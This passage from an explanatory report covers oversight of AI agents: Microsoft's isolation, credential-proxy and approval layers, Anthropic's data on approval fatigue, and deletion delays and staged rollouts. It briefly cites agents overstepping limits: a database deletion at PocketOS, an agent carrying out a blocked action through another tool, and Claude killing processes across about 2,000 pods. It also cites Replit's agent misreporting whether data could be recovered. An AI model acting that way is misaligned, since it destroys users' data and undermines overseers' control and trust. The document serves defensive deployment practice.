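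Microsoft argues that having a person approve every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, because the engineer is still operating the system "one click at a time". But an agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident and change its plan between any two of them. If the engineer approves only the original plan, nobody checks the later changes. Microsoft therefore put four layers of controls outside the agent's reach, like the hard limits that trading firms use.

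The first layer is isolation. The agent's code runs in its own small virtual machine, where it can't read or change the software that controls the agent and can contact only approved addresses. If the agent tried to send a screenshot to an unapproved outside service, the network would block it.

The second layer keeps real credentials out of that machine. The agent's tools receive a placeholder, and a separate proxy replaces it with a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If PocketOS had used this arrangement, a placeholder for changing a domain could not have been used to delete a volume. A legitimate command can still return a password in its results, so Microsoft is also testing software that removes secrets before the model sees them.

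The third layer determines which actions need approval. An independent checker scores the operation, its target and the evidence supporting the operation. Restarting an unresponsive test server might proceed without approval, while shutting down an important machine with two checks missing would need a person's approval. The fourth layer limits the agent to what its user is permitted to do, so a junior employee can't use it to make changes reserved for administrators.

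Microsoft is still building the third layer. Under its current rules, the agent may read freely, a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. But Microsoft also writes that the new layer already lets the agent take low-risk actions before it pauses for a person, so it is unclear how many changes the agent makes alone. Microsoft recently closed another gap that had let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool.

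The published results are inconclusive. *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) reports more than 1,300 agents, 35,000 incidents mitigated and over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. Another Microsoft post reports the same number of incidents "handled autonomously" and 50,000 hours saved in nine months, an average of about 5,600 a month. Rapid growth or a different way of counting could explain the difference. In August, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 1.5 million incidents "processed", which may include incidents the agent only investigated.

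None of these posts reports how often the agent made a harmful change, how often engineers rejected its proposals, or how it compared with engineers working without it. They show that Microsoft uses the agent widely, but another company would need those figures to judge how much the agent could safely do alone.

### How supervision changes with experience

Users often decide for themselves how closely to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow sessions from start to finish. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic's customers made through its API. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading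 the data, so they had a Claude model classify it.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code runs without asking for approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and the point where it next stops. Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

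Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The two groups may also have differed from the start, with heavy users preferring less supervision. The figures cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

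The researchers found that 80% of the API calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. The figures for human involvement are upper limits because the model sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none.

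The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 in the sample. If they were spread evenly, a job of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers, but the researchers couldn't measure this because they saw each API call separately and couldn't group the calls into jobs. They also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests or see any later human review.

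The model may also have misjudged which actions were reversible. For example, a model could not tell from the word "delete" alone that Railway's API, unlike its dashboard, had no undo. An organisation therefore has to test whether it can undo each action in its own systems.

### Evidence or habit

Users could reasonably loosen their supervision after checking hundreds of an agent's actions and finding few mistakes, but they might also do it because they are tired of clicking "approve". Anthropic's study does not follow individual users' decisions closely enough to show which reason applies. The rise in interruptions suggests experienced users are paying attention, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

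Later evidence points more towards habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. As with the café buyer, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one ordinary request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

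Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most approvals with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so 13.6% may be too low for a company's engineers. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall during a session, because they were the same throughout. The fall suggests that testers had begun to approve many commands out of habit.

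The checker blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands but let 116 through, so it can't replace restricted permissions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This fallback is weak because the user may by then be deep in a long session, when the testers performed worst.

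A better fallback might stop the work and ask the user to review a new plan, with the blocked actions listed. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. That could mean they read plans more carefully than permission requests, or that the plans need more changes.

Interrupting the agent also does little against a sudden action. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and even an attentive engineer would probably have read the command only after Railway had carried it out. Interruption works best when mistakes develop slowly or are reversible.

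An organisation can decide in advance what evidence would justify looser supervision, as Utah did when it tied each reduction in physicians' review to a number of patients. The organisation should count each type of action separately. For example, an agent could restart servers on its own after engineers have reviewed 300 restarts and found no serious errors, but those restarts would not be evidence of good judgement in deleting data.

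### Limits based on what people can undo

Reversibility gives a practical way to decide how much freedom an agent should have. These limits are invented examples:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a server's logs | Yes, unless the data leave the company | Allowed, with outside addresses blocked |
| Restart a server | Mostly, after a short interruption | Three an hour without approval |
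| Change a setting | Yes, if the system saved the old value | Allowed after the system saves it |
| Delete a volume | Only before the deletion takes effect | Seven-day delay, with an alert to the owner |
| Email all customers | No | A person approves the text and the list |

The restart limit exists because reversible actions can still do serious damage when combined. Restarting one server might interrupt a few customers for a minute, but restarting all of them could shut down the whole service. In one internal session, Anthropic's checker stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs).

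A delayed deletion is reversible only if

time to notice + time to cancel < delay

Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. A 48-hour delay would already have expired. PocketOS noticed its loss quickly because customers used the database constantly, but a company might not miss an archive for weeks. The alert should therefore go to someone on duty, and the delay should be longer for data that people rarely use. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the queue of pending deletions.

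### Releasing an agent to a small share of traffic

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) provides a checklist for organisations deploying an agent. Before release, an organisation should record every step the agent takes, set measurable acceptance criteria, and run complete tasks in an environment that closely resembles the live one. Testers should check the files and database records the agent changed as well as its final answer. The PocketOS case shows that the test environment must also contain no keys to the live system.

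Under the checklist, the organisation should also decide which actions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards and which the agent may take alone. It should also prepare a procedure for returning to the previous version (rollback). Huo and colleagues point out that no accepted measure shows when an agent has been tested enough.

A gradual release, a form of staged deployment, limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. Engineers send a small, random share of requests to the new version while the old one handles the rest. If the new version performs badly, software automatically sends all requests back to the old one. The checklist does not set thresholds for these steps, but an organisation can calculate its own.

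Imagine a hosting company whose agent handles 20,000 customer requests a day. The present version fails on 2% of them, meaning that staff have to correct or redo the work. The company releases a new version in stages of five days each:

| Share of requests | Requests in five days | Failures expected at 2% | Roll back on reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 30 failures |
| 10% | 10,000 | 200 | 240 failures |
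| 50% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 failures |

If the new version finishes a stage below the threshold, the company promotes it to the next one. The thresholds are above the expected numbers because even a good version will, by chance, fail more often than expected in some weeks. If the new version also fails 2% of the time, there is about a 2% chance that the company will roll it back by mistake in the first stage. If it fails 4% of the time, there is about a 96% chance that the company will roll it back in that stage.

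A version that fails 3% of the time is harder to detect. It has roughly an even chance of passing the first stage, where it would produce about 30 failures. In the second stage it would produce about 300, well above the threshold of 240, so the company would almost certainly catch it. Small early stages protect customers from severe faults, and larger later stages let the company detect modest declines in quality.

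The first threshold also limits the damage from a badly broken version. If the new version fails half the time, it will reach 30 failures after about 60 requests, which takes about seven hours. If everyone had the new version, it would fail about 3,000 times in that period. This assumes that the company learns of each failure at once. If customers take a day to complain, about 100 more requests will fail at the first stage before the rollback. The company should therefore wait for late complaints before each promotion.

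It should also compare the two versions over the same five days. If a network fault pushes both failure rates to 5%, the new version will cross the threshold even though it didn't cause the failures. Rolling it back would be a harmless precaution, but the company should repeat the stage before rejecting the version.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose the new version also deletes the wrong customer's volume once in every 10,000 requests. The failure thresholds will not detect this, because one extra failure barely changes the total. The company therefore adds a rule that a single wrongful deletion triggers an immediate rollback.

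The chance of such a deletion is only about 10% in the first stage, but it rises to about 67% by the end of the second stage, after 11,000 requests. When the deletion happens, the software may switch back to the old version within seconds, but the customer's data are still gone because a rollback only changes which version handles later requests.

Gradual release still helps, because at the first stage the new version would delete the wrong volume about once every 50 days, compared with twice a day if it handled every request. This reduces the number of victims but not how much each one loses. To reduce each victim's loss, the company needs a limit that works before the deletion takes effect, such as a seven-day delay. The rollback could then also cancel every deletion the new version had requested and send the list to a person for review.

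This requires a log that links each action to the version that took it. Huo and colleagues recommend keeping such records for at least the whole rollout. The company also needs an undo procedure for each kind of change. For example, if the new version has saved customer records in a format that the old version can't read, switching back could cause a second failure. The company can't take back an email that a customer has read, so the new version should draft emails without sending them until people have reviewed enough drafts.

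Huo and colleagues suggest trying to repair a failed task before rolling back or escalating, for example by asking the agent to reflect on its error and try again. This is reasonable when the agent has written faulty code in a test environment, but risky in a live system because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. After a serious error, it is safer to withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and let it only read and advise while a person handles the recovery.

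That person should check the backups directly, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. Companies should also practise restoring a database before they need to. If PocketOS had tried to rebuild its system without the Railway volume, it would have discovered before April that its latest separate backup was months old.
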